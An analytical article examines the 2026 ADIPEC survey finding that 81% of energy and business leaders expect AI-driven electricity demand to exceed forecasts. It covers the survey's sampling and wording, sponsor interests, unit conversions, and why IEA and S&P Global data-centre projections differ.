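# The 2026 ADIPEC survey on AI electricity demand: are current forecasts too low?

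## What the survey found and the terms needed to read it

The organisers of an Abu Dhabi energy conference published the ADIPEC survey of opinion among energy and business leaders in October 2026. Of the respondents, 81% expect electricity demand from artificial intelligence to exceed current forecasts, including 32% who expect it to be much higher. That leaves 49% who presumably expect it to be somewhat higher, though rounding could put this share anywhere from 48% to 50%.

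The exact figure of 81% comes from *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives* (Essaid, 2026), published on 22 October in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. ADIPEC's own announcement gives only "more than four in five", as EconoTimes noted in *ADIPEC Survey Finds Executives Expect AI to Push Power Demand Higher* (2026). The two figures are consistent, and a difference of one percentage point would not matter.

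The 81% and 32% figures don't measure how far respondents expect demand to exceed forecasts. The 81% includes anyone who thinks AI will use more electricity than forecast, whether 2% more or twice as much. The only distinction is the phrase "much higher", which each respondent had to interpret. EconoTimes cautioned that the answers are views and include no separate estimate of AI's consumption. It gave no breakdown of the other 19%, who may think the forecasts are about right or too high, or may have no opinion.

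### The conference and its report

The Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition and Conference (ADIPEC) is a trade fair. The exhibitions company dmg events organises it, and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, hosts it. The National's *Power equals knowledge* (2025) put attendance at 220,000 in 2025, with many visitors there to buy and sell oilfield equipment and many others curious about AI and its energy use. The 2026 event ran from 2 to 5 November. According to Rahman's *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* (2026), the Iran war and the use of AI in oil and gas operations dominated the discussions.

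Rising electricity demand was already a theme at ADIPEC before the survey. Sultan Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive and the UAE's industry minister, predicted at the opening of the 2025 conference that data centres' power use would quadruple by 2040. ADIPEC's *AI & Digitalisation Report* repeats his prediction.

The survey results appeared on 22 October 2026, eleven days before the conference opened, in the *ADIPEC Global Energy Report 2026: Power Shift*. ADIPEC's press release, *Global energy industry demonstrates confidence through uncertainty* (2026), describes the report as "inaugural", which suggests that the organisers plan a series. According to the release, the survey covered more than 1,800 business and energy leaders across 10 markets. ADIPEC led with the finding that 85% see energy as a more attractive investment than it was five years ago, rather than with AI. The National put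 AI's electricity demand in a headline.

Three other answers concern AI or electricity supply. Waters reported in *ADIPEC survey highlights confidence in Middle East energy sector* that 71% of respondents see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, and that 43% expect technology and AI companies to gain the most influence over the world's energy in the next ten years, ahead of governments, financial institutions and established energy companies. The widest agreement in the survey was on energy sources, with 93% saying that meeting future demand will take growth in several sources rather than one dominant source.

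These answers are consistent with the 81% but add little support to it. A person can think AI is a good opportunity for energy companies and also think the forecasts of its electricity use are right. The 93% would make sense even if data centres used no more electricity than expected, because factories, air conditioners and electric cars need electricity too.

Another answer gives a reason to expect lower electricity use. Respondents ranked delays in building and connecting grids as the second-biggest barrier to meeting future demand, after geopolitics, as EconoTimes reported in *ADIPEC Survey Finds 85% See Stronger Energy Investment Appeal* (2026). A data centre that waits three years for a connection uses no grid electricity during that time, however much its owner wants. Whether the two answers conflict depends on whether "demand" means the electricity customers want or the electricity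 they use.

### Demand, power and energy

In energy statistics, electricity demand usually means the electricity customers use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based body with 32 member countries, uses "demand" and "consumption" almost interchangeably when it writes about data centres, and its forecasts are of consumption. Developers and utilities often use "demand" to mean the supply customers are asking for, whether or not anyone can deliver it. An executive looking at a long queue of proposed projects could expect demand in this second sense to far exceed the forecasts while consumption stays close to them.

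"Power" also has two meanings. In The National's headline it means electricity. Engineers use it for the rate at which a building draws electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount of electricity the building draws over a period, so power is to energy roughly as a car's speed is to the distance it covers. A site that draws one gigawatt for 1,000 hours uses one terawatt-hour (TWh) of energy.

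Developers announce data centres in megawatts or gigawatts, since the size of the grid connection depends on the most power the site will ever draw. Forecasters generally give a year's electricity use in terawatt-hours. To compare a newly announced 1 GW campus with a forecast, a reader needs to know how much power the campus will draw on average over the year.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

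The measure of how hard a site runs is its load factor: the average power it draws over a year, divided by the maximum it can draw. A year has 8,760 hours. A 1 GW site running flat out for all of them would use 8.76 TWh. At a load factor of 80% the sum is

1 GW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 TWh.

Seven terawatt-hours a year per gigawatt is a useful rule of thumb, but it assumes an average load of 80%, and real sites can fall well short of that. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the IEA's 2026 report on AI and energy, explains that operators fill a new data centre with servers gradually and often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first. A campus with a 1 GW connection that draws an average of 300 MW in its first year uses about 2.6 TWh. AI workloads also vary from moment to moment, and the IEA describes repeated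 swings in server load of more than half the rated capacity within a second. The grid connection has to handle those peaks, even though annual consumption depends on the average load.

A second ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1 would mean that the computers used all the electricity. At a PUE of 1.25, the site needs another 25 units for every 100 the computers use. Cooling takes much of this extra electricity because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. According to the IEA, one rack of AI servers gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

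PUE matters for the conversion because "a 1 GW data centre" can describe the capacity of the whole site or of the computers alone. If it means the whole site, the data centre uses 7 TWh a year at an 80% load factor, as above. If it means the computers alone and the PUE is 1.25, the site can draw 1.25 GW and uses nearly 8.8 TWh a year at the same load factor. The second figure is a quarter higher only because capacity is defined differently. The datafile that accompanies the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) lists installed capacity, PUE, load factor and electricity consumption. A reader can calculate consumption from the other three if it is clear what the capacity covers.

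Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA, which expects the total to roughly double by 2030. Averaged over the year, 485 TWh is a draw of about 55 GW, which would require about 69 GW of data centre capacity at an 80% load factor.

The 2025 total was 17%, or about 70 TWh, higher than the year before. Ten 1 GW campuses running at 80% of capacity would use that much in a year. Al Jaber's prediction of fourfold growth between 2025 and 2040 works out to about 10% a year, well below the 2025 growth rate.

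Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. Global consumption is heading for about 30,700 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, and 485 TWh is 1.6% of that. The share can be much larger locally because data centres cluster. They use around 20% of the metered supply in Ireland and 25% of the electricity in Virginia, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. Executives' sense of how fast demand is growing may therefore depend a good deal on where they work.

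### All data centres and AI-focused ones

The 485 TWh covers all kinds of data centres, and much of their work is unrelated to AI, such as storing files, processing payments, carrying email and streaming films. An AI-focused data centre is built mainly for the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and it tends to be much bigger than the others. According to the IEA, a conventional site may draw 10 to 25 MW, while a large AI-focused one can have a capacity of 100 MW or more and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. At an 80% load factor, a 100 MW site would use 0.7 TWh a year, or about 7,000 kilowatt-hours for each of those households.

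Electricity use also grew faster at AI-focused sites, rising by 50% in 2025 compared with 17% for data centres as a whole. The IEA also reports that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for only the most advanced of these sites, more than tripled in 18 months. A new building adds all of its capacity, measured in gigawatts, to the count at once, but its electricity use builds up over the following months as servers arrive and start work, so the rise in capacity does not mean that electricity use tripled.

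The two growth rates suggest that AI-focused sites probably used less than half of the 485 TWh. If their use rose by half during 2025, a third of their use that year was new. Unless other data centres cut their consumption, that new use cannot exceed the whole sector's growth of 70 TWh, which gives AI-focused sites a rough ceiling of three times that, or 210 TWh.

Even a precise figure for AI-focused sites would not exactly measure AI's electricity use, because some AI work runs in ordinary data centres and AI-focused sites can do other jobs. The survey's term, "AI-driven electricity demand", does not exactly match either AI-focused sites or all data centres, and the size of the error the executives are predicting depends on which category is used. Suppose AI-focused sites used 200 TWh in a given year and other data centres used 285 TWh. A forecast that was 20% too low for AI-focused sites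 but right for the others would be only about 8% too low for all data centres.

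## Who was asked and how much weight the 81% can bear

Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, carried out the research behind the ADIPEC survey between August and October 2026. According to EconoTimes, it ran two polls. One surveyed 1,528 decision-makers in energy, manufacturing, finance and investment, and technology (including AI), and the other surveyed 304 oil and gas leaders in 10 markets. The research also included interviews with executives, but interviews don't usually produce percentages, so the 81% presumably comes from one or both of the polls.

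Only EconoTimes gives this split, but its figures of 1,528 and 304 add up to 1,832, which fits ADIPEC's announced total of more than 1,800. It is less clear whether the 10 markets apply to both polls. EconoTimes mentions them in connection with the oil and gas poll, while ADIPEC applies them to the whole survey. Both can be right if the two polls covered the same places. EconoTimes doesn't list the markets. They matter because an executive in Ireland has first-hand experience of a data-centre boom that executives in many other countries lack.

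### Are they energy executives?

Essaid's headline in The National attributes the 81% to "energy executives". A day earlier, Sergie (2026), in *Survey* on the news site Semafor, had used the same phrase in the headline but "more than 1,800 people" in the summary underneath. The summary's description is safer because energy is only one of the four fields in the larger poll.

EconoTimes does not report how many respondents work in each field. If the four fields were equal in size, 382 people in the larger poll would work in energy. Adding the 304 oil and gas leaders gives 686, or 37% of all respondents. If half of the larger poll worked in energy, the share would rise to 58%. In either case, a large part of the sample would work outside energy.

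Waters attributes the AI finding to "energy insiders", which is most likely a loose name for everyone in the survey, including bankers and manufacturers, rather than a narrower group. Waters uses the same phrase for the 85% who find energy a more attractive investment than five years ago, and EconoTimes describes that 85% as "surveyed decision-makers".

Someone who plans data centres for a technology company probably knows more about AI's electricity use than someone who manages an oilfield, and a bank that finances the buildings sees the plans early. A car-parts manufacturer may know no more about electricity forecasts than the general public. This mixture isn't a fault in itself, but the 81% would count all of these people equally unless Kekst CNC weighted the answers.

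### Which respondents the 81% covers

EconoTimes doesn't specify whether the AI answer came from one poll or both. The two questionnaires seem to have differed at least in part, because Waters reports that around half of oil and gas producers named Asia Pacific and the Middle East among their most important customer regions, a question meant for companies that sell oil or gas. The AI question may therefore have gone to everybody, only to the larger group or only to the oil and gas leaders, and the headline figure's sample size and margin of error depend on which group answered it.

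| If the 81% covers | Respondents | Number expecting AI to exceed forecasts | Margin of error, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both polls together | 1,832 | about 1,484 | 1.8 points either way |
| The larger poll only | 1,528 | about 1,238 | 2.0 points |
| Oil and gas leaders only | 304 | about 246 | 4.4 points |

If Kekst CNC simply added the two polls together, the oil and gas leaders would be a sixth of the sample, too few to produce the result by themselves. Even if all 304 of them expected AI electricity demand to exceed the forecasts, 77% of the other 1,528 respondents would have to agree for the total to reach 81%. If only half of the oil and gas leaders expected it, the figure for the others would have to be 87%. Distrust of oil companies on this subject is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the combined figure. It would matter much more if the 81% came from the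 304 alone.

### Sampling error

A random sample can differ from the population behind it by luck. Pollsters describe the likely size of that difference with a margin of error, chosen so that in about 95 samples out of 100 the true share lies within the margin of the sample's result. For a share *p* and a sample of *n* people, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If the 1,832 respondents were a random sample, the 81% figure would have a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 79% and 83%. For the 304 oil and gas leaders alone, the range would be about 77% to 85%. In the combined sample, the 32% figure for those who expect AI's demand to be "much higher" than forecast would have a margin of about 2 points.

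Results for single countries would be far less certain. If the 304 oil and gas leaders were spread evenly over 10 markets, each market would have about 30 of them and a margin of error of 14 points either way. Opinion does vary by region on at least one subject. EconoTimes, citing Semafor, reports that 64% of all respondents thought the energy system had proved more resilient than they expected, while about a third of executives in Asia's energy-consuming economies thought it had proved less resilient. EconoTimes gives no regional split for the AI answer.

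All these margins are valid only if Kekst CNC drew people at random from a known population, which is hard to do with executives because there is no complete list of the world's decision-makers in energy, technology, finance and manufacturing. Polling firms instead use commercial panels, clients' contacts or business directories, and take whoever agrees to answer. EconoTimes doesn't explain how Kekst CNC found its respondents. A conference organiser has its own large contact list, and a poll of past ADIPEC visitors would differ from a poll of executives who had never heard of the event.

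A small difference in willingness to answer can outweigh the sampling error. Suppose 68% of these executives think the forecasts are too low, and they are twice as likely as the others to take part, perhaps because the subject interests them more. The sample would then contain 136 people (68 × 2) who think the forecasts are too low for every 32 who don't, or 81%. The poll would be 13 points too high, with a stated margin of error of less than 2 points. Polling ten times as many people in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the 13-point error.

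The bias could also make the 81% too low. If people who think the forecasts are too low were busier, and so only half as likely to answer as others, the true share would be about 90%.

By the same arithmetic, the true share could be as low as 50% only if executives who think the forecasts are too low were more than four times as likely to take part as everyone else. That would be a large difference, even for a poll branded by an energy conference. It's therefore reasonable to believe that most people of the kind Kekst CNC reached would say AI's electricity demand will exceed current forecasts. The exact figure of 81% is less reliable, and a five-point difference between this survey and another would mean very little.

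### The missing question

EconoTimes prints neither the survey question nor the list of answers. It words the stronger answer as "much higher" in one article and "substantially higher" in another. Waters also uses "much higher", which is probably closer to the original.

The answer options could change the result considerably. If respondents had a balanced scale of five answers, from "much higher" through "about the same" to "much lower", plus "don't know", then 81% choosing one of the top two would show striking agreement. If there was no "don't know" option, people who have never read a forecast would have had to guess. After several years of news about giant data centres, many of them would pick "higher". Their answers would reflect a belief that AI is growing fast, which the forecasts also show.

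Answers to a question about exceeding forecasts also depend on what respondents think the forecasts are. An executive who believes that data centres will use 800 TWh in 2030 and that forecasters expect 600 TWh would answer "higher". If the forecast was really 950 TWh, the executive's own estimate would imply that the forecast is too high. Kekst CNC could have guarded against this by asking respondents for their own figure for a named year and comparing the answers with published projections.

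The full *ADIPEC Global Energy Report* may include these details. Survey reports often print the question and the number of people who answered it beneath each chart, and a note like that would show which respondents the 81% covers.

### What the sponsor and respondents gain, and what they know

The 81% suits ADIPEC's backers, who benefit from the idea that the world needs more energy. ADNOC, the host, sells oil and gas, and the organiser, dmg events, runs a trade fair for companies that hope to supply growing demand. Industrial Tech Mag's *ADIPEC 2026* (2026), a notice for the event published in May, three months before the research began, already lists AI among the causes of rising long-term demand. EconoTimes' *dmg events President Says AI Growth Raises Need for a Broad Energy* (2026) reports that Christopher Hudson, the president of dmg events, told Gulf News at the November conference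 that the growth of AI and data centres increased the industry's need to expand supply while lowering emissions.

None of this makes the answers false. Sponsors usually influence which questions are asked and which answers are publicized. A reader can allow for that by asking how likely the same headline would have been if the forecasts were sound. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the forecasts are too low and that they aren't. Suppose also that an industry survey would produce a large majority for "higher" nine times out of ten if the forecasts were too low, and six times out of ten if they weren't. The survey should then raise the reader's confidence that the forecasts are too low from 50% to 60%. If the industry would give the same answer regardless, the survey should not change the reader's mind at all. These numbers are invented, but I know of no way to interpret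 the 81% without a judgement of this kind.

Respondents' interests are mixed. Companies that sell fuel, turbines or grid equipment benefit if demand rises, while manufacturers that mainly buy electricity have reason to fear competition for it. Technology companies raise money on the expectation of growth, but they also have a reason to understate their electricity consumption, since it can make them unpopular. *Who Pays for Growth?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper cited by EconoTimes, estimated that the arrival of data centres raised US household electricity prices by 2.1%.

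An individual executive gains nothing by answering "higher" in a survey, so deliberate exaggeration is probably rare. Bias is more likely to come from working for a company that has bet on growth, where staff use sales plans based on that growth and meet customers who also expect it.

The same people can also see demand before statisticians do. A turbine manufacturer knows what its customers have ordered for delivery in three years. A utility knows how many developers have asked for a connection, and a technology company knows how many chips it intends to buy. Official figures for electricity use cover only what has already been used. If orders have jumped in the past few months, executives could be right that a forecast from the spring is already out of date.

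This is the best reason to take the survey seriously, but it applies to only some of the respondents, and each sees mainly their own company's part of the market. Orders and requests measure what customers want, which can differ from what they end up using. Forecasters also read company accounts and order figures, so executives have an advantage only to the extent that they know something the forecasters have left out. A one-word poll answer can't show what that is.

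### Other surveys of the industry

A week after the ADIPEC results came out, ADNOC, its international investment company XRG, and Microsoft published another survey. In that survey, 74% of energy leaders expected AI to increase energy consumption by 2030 (Waters, *Powering Possible 2026 report highlights contribution of AI to energy resilience*).

That figure seems inconsistent with the 81%. Current forecasts already show AI using more electricity each year, so anyone who expects it to exceed them should also expect it to increase consumption. The share expecting an increase should therefore be the larger of the two, but it is seven points smaller. The gap may come from different samples or from the wording, because "energy consumption" covers fuel as well as electricity, and some respondents may think AI will save enough energy elsewhere to offset what its data centres use. The two polls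 surveyed similar people within a few months of each other, and seeing the exact questions could help explain why the answers differ.

Only 52% of the energy leaders in the ADNOC and Microsoft survey were confident that existing infrastructure could meet AI's electricity demand, the same share as in 2025. The investments they most often chose to support AI's growth were grid modernisation (67%) and energy storage (42%). Many of them seem to expect equipment shortages, which could limit electricity consumption and are therefore a reason for caution about higher forecasts. The survey also can't serve as an independent check on ADIPEC's, since ADNOC is behind both and Microsoft builds data centres.

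ADNOC has disclosed more about an earlier survey of its own, which it alone commissioned. According to the method note, the survey covered 850 professionals in eight countries, of whom 650 were business decision-makers and 200 belonged to a separate high-level group. The polling firm found them through an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and held 15 longer interviews in Azerbaijan, Brussels and the United States. Such a panel isn't a random sample of executives, but readers who know one was used can at least judge who might be missing.

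The term "energy leaders" is commonly used loosely in the industry. *Demand and disruption*, a 2026 report from the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, applies it to the more than 1,000 people surveyed. DNV's *About Energy Industry Insights* (2026) describes respondents in roles from board members to senior engineers, and the survey also includes industrial customers and specialists in technology, finance and policy. Until 2021 DNV surveyed only the oil and gas sector, so anyone comparing results from before and after that change could mistake a different set of respondents for a change of opinion. Readers of ADIPEC's planned series could make the same mistake if the proportions of its four fields shifted from year to year.

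Recruitment can also change who a survey reaches, even if its questions stay the same. Six partner organisations, including the Institute of Energy Economics in Japan and the Africa Centre for Energy Policy, helped distribute the questionnaire for *The 2026 Global Energy Agenda* (2026) by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. With their help, the survey reached the most respondents in its six-year history. Those respondents came through research and policy networks, so their views could differ from those of people on a trade fair's contact list, even if both groups were equally well informed.

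Energy executives' expectations about AI's electricity use could change as quickly as their expectations about net-zero emissions did. *Energy Agenda 2026*, by the management consultancy Bain, reports when executives have said the world will reach net zero. The most common answer was 2050 or earlier in both the 2023 survey (45%) and the 2024 survey (38%). In the next two surveys it was 2070 or later, with more than 40% each time. The most common answer therefore moved by at least 20 years between the 2024 survey and the next. Executives may have had good reasons to change their minds, since government policy changed too, but the two answers can't both be right. Anyone who had relied on the most common answer of 2023 would have needed a new plan by 2025.

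### How well different groups have forecast AI

The majority in the ADIPEC survey is less authoritative than the survey's size makes it look, because executives don't form their views independently. They read the same news, attend the same conferences and hear the same announcements from technology companies. If 1,832 people each had a 55% chance of being right and decided independently, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. If they all relied on one source with a 55% chance of being right, the majority would also have a 55% chance, however many people Kekst CNC polled.

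Forecasters' past accuracy is a better guide than how many of them agree. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, missed by the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still forecast too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

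This gives the executives some support. People outside the AI industry have tended to underestimate it, and those inside have come closer. The technology and AI respondents in the larger poll might share some of that advantage, though running a technology business isn't the same as leading an AI company. Todd's results don't suggest that bankers or oil executives would do better than the public.

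Todd didn't score electricity forecasts, however, and success in other forecasts doesn't carry over to them. An AI company can double its revenue by charging more or by serving more customers with the same chips. To double its electricity use, it needs more buildings, transformers and power, which all take years to put in place. Forecasters could therefore underestimate AI's revenue and still be right about its electricity use.

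Todd could judge the superforecasters wrong because they gave an amount and a date. "Higher than current forecasts" gives neither, so nobody can later check whether the 81% were right without first deciding which forecast they meant.

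## Which forecasts the answer can be compared with

Kekst CNC polled executives between August and October 2026. At that time, published projections of global data centre electricity use in 2030 ranged from about 945 TWh to almost 1,600 TWh. An executive who expected 1,200 TWh could have truthfully answered either "higher" or "lower", depending on which projection they had in mind.

### The projections in circulation

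Since April 2025, the IEA has published three forecasts of data centre electricity use in 2030. The first, in *Energy and AI*, was about 945 TWh. Use in 2024 was 415 TWh, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's 2026 follow-up, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, forecasts 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, whose author peer-reviewed the first report while at the State Department, described the increase between the two forecasts as marginal.

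The third figure came out too late for the survey's respondents to consider. On 19 November 2026 the IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook*, which projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in one of its policy scenarios, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reported that this is double the current level.

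Forecasts from S&P Global, an American company that sells financial and energy data, are much higher. It estimates that data centres' electricity use could grow by 12% to 16% a year between 2025 and 2030, as Reuters' *S&P Global projects data center power demand to grow 12%-16% annually* reported in March 2026. In its "power sector perspective" scenario, use reaches 1,550 TWh in 2030, about as much as all of Latin America will consume that year. 451 Research, a research unit of the company, projects a rise from 860 TWh in 2025 to 1,587 TWh in 2030. Its base forecast for the United States alone is 728 TWh in 2030, according to S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*.

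Other forecasts use a different horizon or unit. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a one-year forecast that demand will rise from 447 TWh in 2025 to 565 TWh in 2026. The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* forecasts that developers will add nearly 100 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, doubling the world's total.

| Projection | Published | Scope | Start | End | Growth a year | Type |
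|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, *Energy and AI* | April 2025 | World | 415 TWh (2024) | about 945 TWh (2030) | 14.7% | Base case |
| IEA, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* | 2026 | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) | 14.4% | Base case |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook* | November 2026 | World | about half the 2030 figure | about 1,000 TWh (2030) | about 15% | Policy scenario |
| S&P Global, 451 Research | 2025 | World | 860 TWh (2025) | 1,587 TWh (2030) | 13.0% | Single projection |
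| S&P Global, "power sector perspective" | March 2026 | World | 740–880 TWh (2025, implied) | 1,550 TWh (2030) | 12–16% | One of several scenarios |
| S&P Global, top of its growth range | March 2026 | World | 860 TWh (2025, assumed) | about 1,800 TWh (2030, calculated) | 16% | High case |
| S&P Global, 451 Research | 2026 edition | United States | 366 TWh (2025) | 728 TWh (2030) | 14.7% | Base case |
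| IANS | June 2026 | World | 447 TWh (2025) | 565 TWh (2026) | 26.4% | One-year forecast |
| JLL | 2026 | World, capacity only | about 100 GW (2025, implied) | about 200 GW (2030) | 14% | Capacity forecast |

Every row covers all data centres, whether or not they run AI. The growth rates vary much less than the totals. Excluding the one-year forecast, the rates are all between 12% and 16%, whereas the highest published total for 2030 is 68% above the lowest.

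Forecasts can vary even within one company. Speakers at an S&P webinar in June 2026 expected data centres' power demand to more than double between 2026 and 2030 (S&P Global, 2026). Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, which is above the range the company gave in March.

People in Abu Dhabi's energy industry had also heard forecasts for 2040. At ADIPEC, Al Jaber predicted that data centres' power use would grow fourfold. Two months later, an audience at another conference in the city heard a forecast of a 500% rise, according to The National's *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand*. Taken literally, a 500% rise means six times as much. From 485 TWh in 2025, fourfold growth would mean 1,940 TWh in 2040, and sixfold growth would mean 2,910 TWh. ADIPEC's regular visitors may well have had one of these forecasts in mind, but neither can be compared with a figure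 for 2030.

### Base cases, policy scenarios and high cases

A base case is a forecaster's central projection. The IEA's 950 TWh, which it calls a "central projection", is the closest figure in the table to what most people mean by a forecast. Actual use should have a fair chance of ending up above or below a well-made base case, so saying that AI electricity use will exceed one is a fairly modest claim.

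A policy scenario answers a narrower question: what would happen if governments followed a given set of policies? The *World Energy Outlook* has three main scenarios, which Evans (2026), in *IEA*, a guide to the new edition on the climate site Carbon Brief, defines as follows:

- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already passed into law or brought into force.
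- The Stated Policies Scenario, the source of the 1,000 TWh, adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect. It doesn't assume that they will keep every pledge.
- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario works backwards from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and sets out what it would take to get there.

The IEA doesn't regard any of these scenarios as a prediction. It described those in the previous year's edition as "none of which is a forecast" (*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). It does use the word for its shorter-range work on electricity, such as *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, which forecasts that the world's electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Strictly, then, the 1,000 TWh figure isn't one of the "current forecasts", although newspapers report it as one. Demand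 above the net-zero scenario would be even weaker evidence that forecasts are too low, since that scenario describes a target.

A high case shows how much electricity would be consumed if most of the uncertain factors pushed consumption up. Forecasters don't expect consumption to exceed the high case, so an executive who does is making a much bolder claim than one who expects it to exceed only the base case.

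S&P evidently has a scenario above 1,550 TWh. The name "power sector perspective" implies a counterpart from the technology sector, and S&P Global's *5 signposts shaping the future of global data center power demand* (2025) says the company's forecasts use different approaches for the two sectors. Two rough calculations suggest how high the other scenario might go. Growth of 16% a year from 860 TWh leads to about 1,800 TWh in 2030. Alternatively, S&P expects data centres to use 6% of the world's electricity by 2030. The IEA expects world consumption of 33,600 TWh that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, and 6% of that is about 2,000 TWh.

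S&P's 6% doesn't fit the 1,550 TWh scenario. If 1,550 TWh were 6% of the total, the world would use 25,800 TWh in 2030, less than the 28,600 TWh it used in 2025 by the IEA's count. Either the 6% belongs to the higher scenario, or S&P measures world consumption more narrowly. I estimate the higher scenario at between 1,800 and 2,000 TWh, but S&P has not published that range.

### AI's electricity and everyone else's

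An executive could easily compare a guess about AI's electricity with a forecast for all data centres.

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. Based on their growth rate, we calculated earlier that they used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, so they would use at most 630 TWh in 2030. At least 320 TWh of the 950 TWh would then go to other data centres. Investment is shifting towards AI faster than this split suggests. In the new *World Energy Outlook*, about three quarters of additional data-centre investment goes to sites dedicated to AI, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

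JLL divides the total by type of workload rather than by type of building. It estimates that AI made up about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025 and could make up half by 2030. If the IEA's totals for electricity use were divided in the same proportions, AI's use would rise from about 120 TWh in 2025 to 475 TWh in 2030. AI may well use more electricity per unit of work than other computing does, in which case both figures are too low.

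An executive who expects AI to use 600 TWh in 2030 could answer "higher", "about the same" or "lower", depending on the forecast used for comparison. That figure is well above the 475 TWh derived from JLL's shares, slightly below the ceiling for AI-focused sites, and far below the IEA's 950 TWh for all data centres. The ceiling is only a rough upper limit, and the IEA figure is the wrong comparison because it includes non-AI computing.

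### Why S&P's total is so far above the IEA's

The gap between 950 TWh and 1,550 TWh looks like a disagreement about the future. Working backwards from S&P's growth range gives a different picture. If the range applies to the 1,550 TWh scenario, the starting figure for 2025 must be

1,550 ÷ 1.12⁵ = 880 TWh at 12% a year, or

1,550 ÷ 1.16⁵ = 738 TWh at 16% a year.

Both figures are far above the IEA's 485 TWh for the same year. The 860 TWh from 451 Research lies inside this range, so S&P probably starts from about that figure. It also fits S&P's statement that data centres use 2% to 3% of the world's electricity today, since 860 TWh is 3% of 28,600 TWh, while the IEA's 485 TWh is 1.7%.

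S&P's scenario has data centres' electricity use growing from 860 to 1,550 TWh, or 12.5% a year. The IEA's central projection has it growing faster, at 14.4% a year, although its final total is 600 TWh lower. Applying S&P's growth range of 12% to 16% a year to the IEA's starting figure gives 855 to 1,019 TWh in 2030, a range that includes both of the IEA's latest figures, 950 and 1,000 TWh.

So the two organisations roughly agree about growth. What they disagree about is how much electricity data centres were already using in 2025.

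S&P's 2030 forecast is 1.7 times the IEA's for the world and 1.7 times Columbia Business School's for the United States, the largest data-centre market. Columbia projects about 425 TWh for the United States, which would be 45% of the IEA's world total. In S&P's 451 Research data, the American share is 46%. An error confined to a few hundred buildings in Virginia or Texas wouldn't produce the same proportional gap for the country and the world, which suggests that the forecasters differ in what they count or how they convert it into terawatt-hours.

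The forecasts may count different buildings. Some tallies include cryptocurrency mines or the small server rooms in company offices, and others leave them out. These differences could explain part of the 375 TWh gap in 2025, but explaining all of it would require about 54 GW of extra sites running at 80% of capacity, which is more than half of all the capacity implied by JLL's forecast.

The conversion from capacity to energy could explain more of the difference. JLL's forecast implies that the world had roughly 100 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. If that figure covers whole sites, and they draw 55% of their capacity on average, they use about 482 TWh a year, almost exactly the IEA's figure. If it covers only the computers, a PUE of 1.25 and a load factor of 80% give 876 TWh, within 2% of S&P's figure. Neither forecaster necessarily made these assumptions, and JLL's 100 GW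 is a round number. The example shows only that two analysts could make reasonable-sounding assumptions about the same buildings and arrive at totals this far apart.

The 2025 total for data centres is also an estimate, because nobody has meter readings for all of them. The IEA asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. The forecast reported by IANS starts from a third value, 447 TWh, which is 8% below the IEA's. Estimates of the world's total electricity use vary too. The IEA put the 2025 figure at 28,200 TWh in its annual report, according to Down To Earth, and at 28,600 TWh in its mid-year update. The 400 TWh difference is nearly as much as all the world's data centres consume in a year.

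I think the difference in method, most likely in the load factor, explains most of the gap between S&P and the IEA. The close match in growth rates and the American share is good evidence that method is the main cause. The evidence for the load factor is circumstantial, and a published breakdown of 451 Research's 860 TWh by capacity and load factor could overturn that explanation.

### When "higher" and "lower" are both right

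An executive's forecast of 1,200 TWh would be 26% above the IEA's central projection and 23% below S&P's scenario. Both comparisons are realistic, since an oil company's planning department might subscribe to S&P's data while a ministry uses the IEA's.

The answer is even harder to interpret if an executive bases their own estimate on one forecaster's method and compares it with the other's forecast. For example, an executive who accepts S&P's 1,550 TWh might see the IEA's 950 TWh in a headline and conclude that forecasters have badly underestimated AI's electricity demand. That executive would answer "much higher" even though they expect slower growth than the IEA does.

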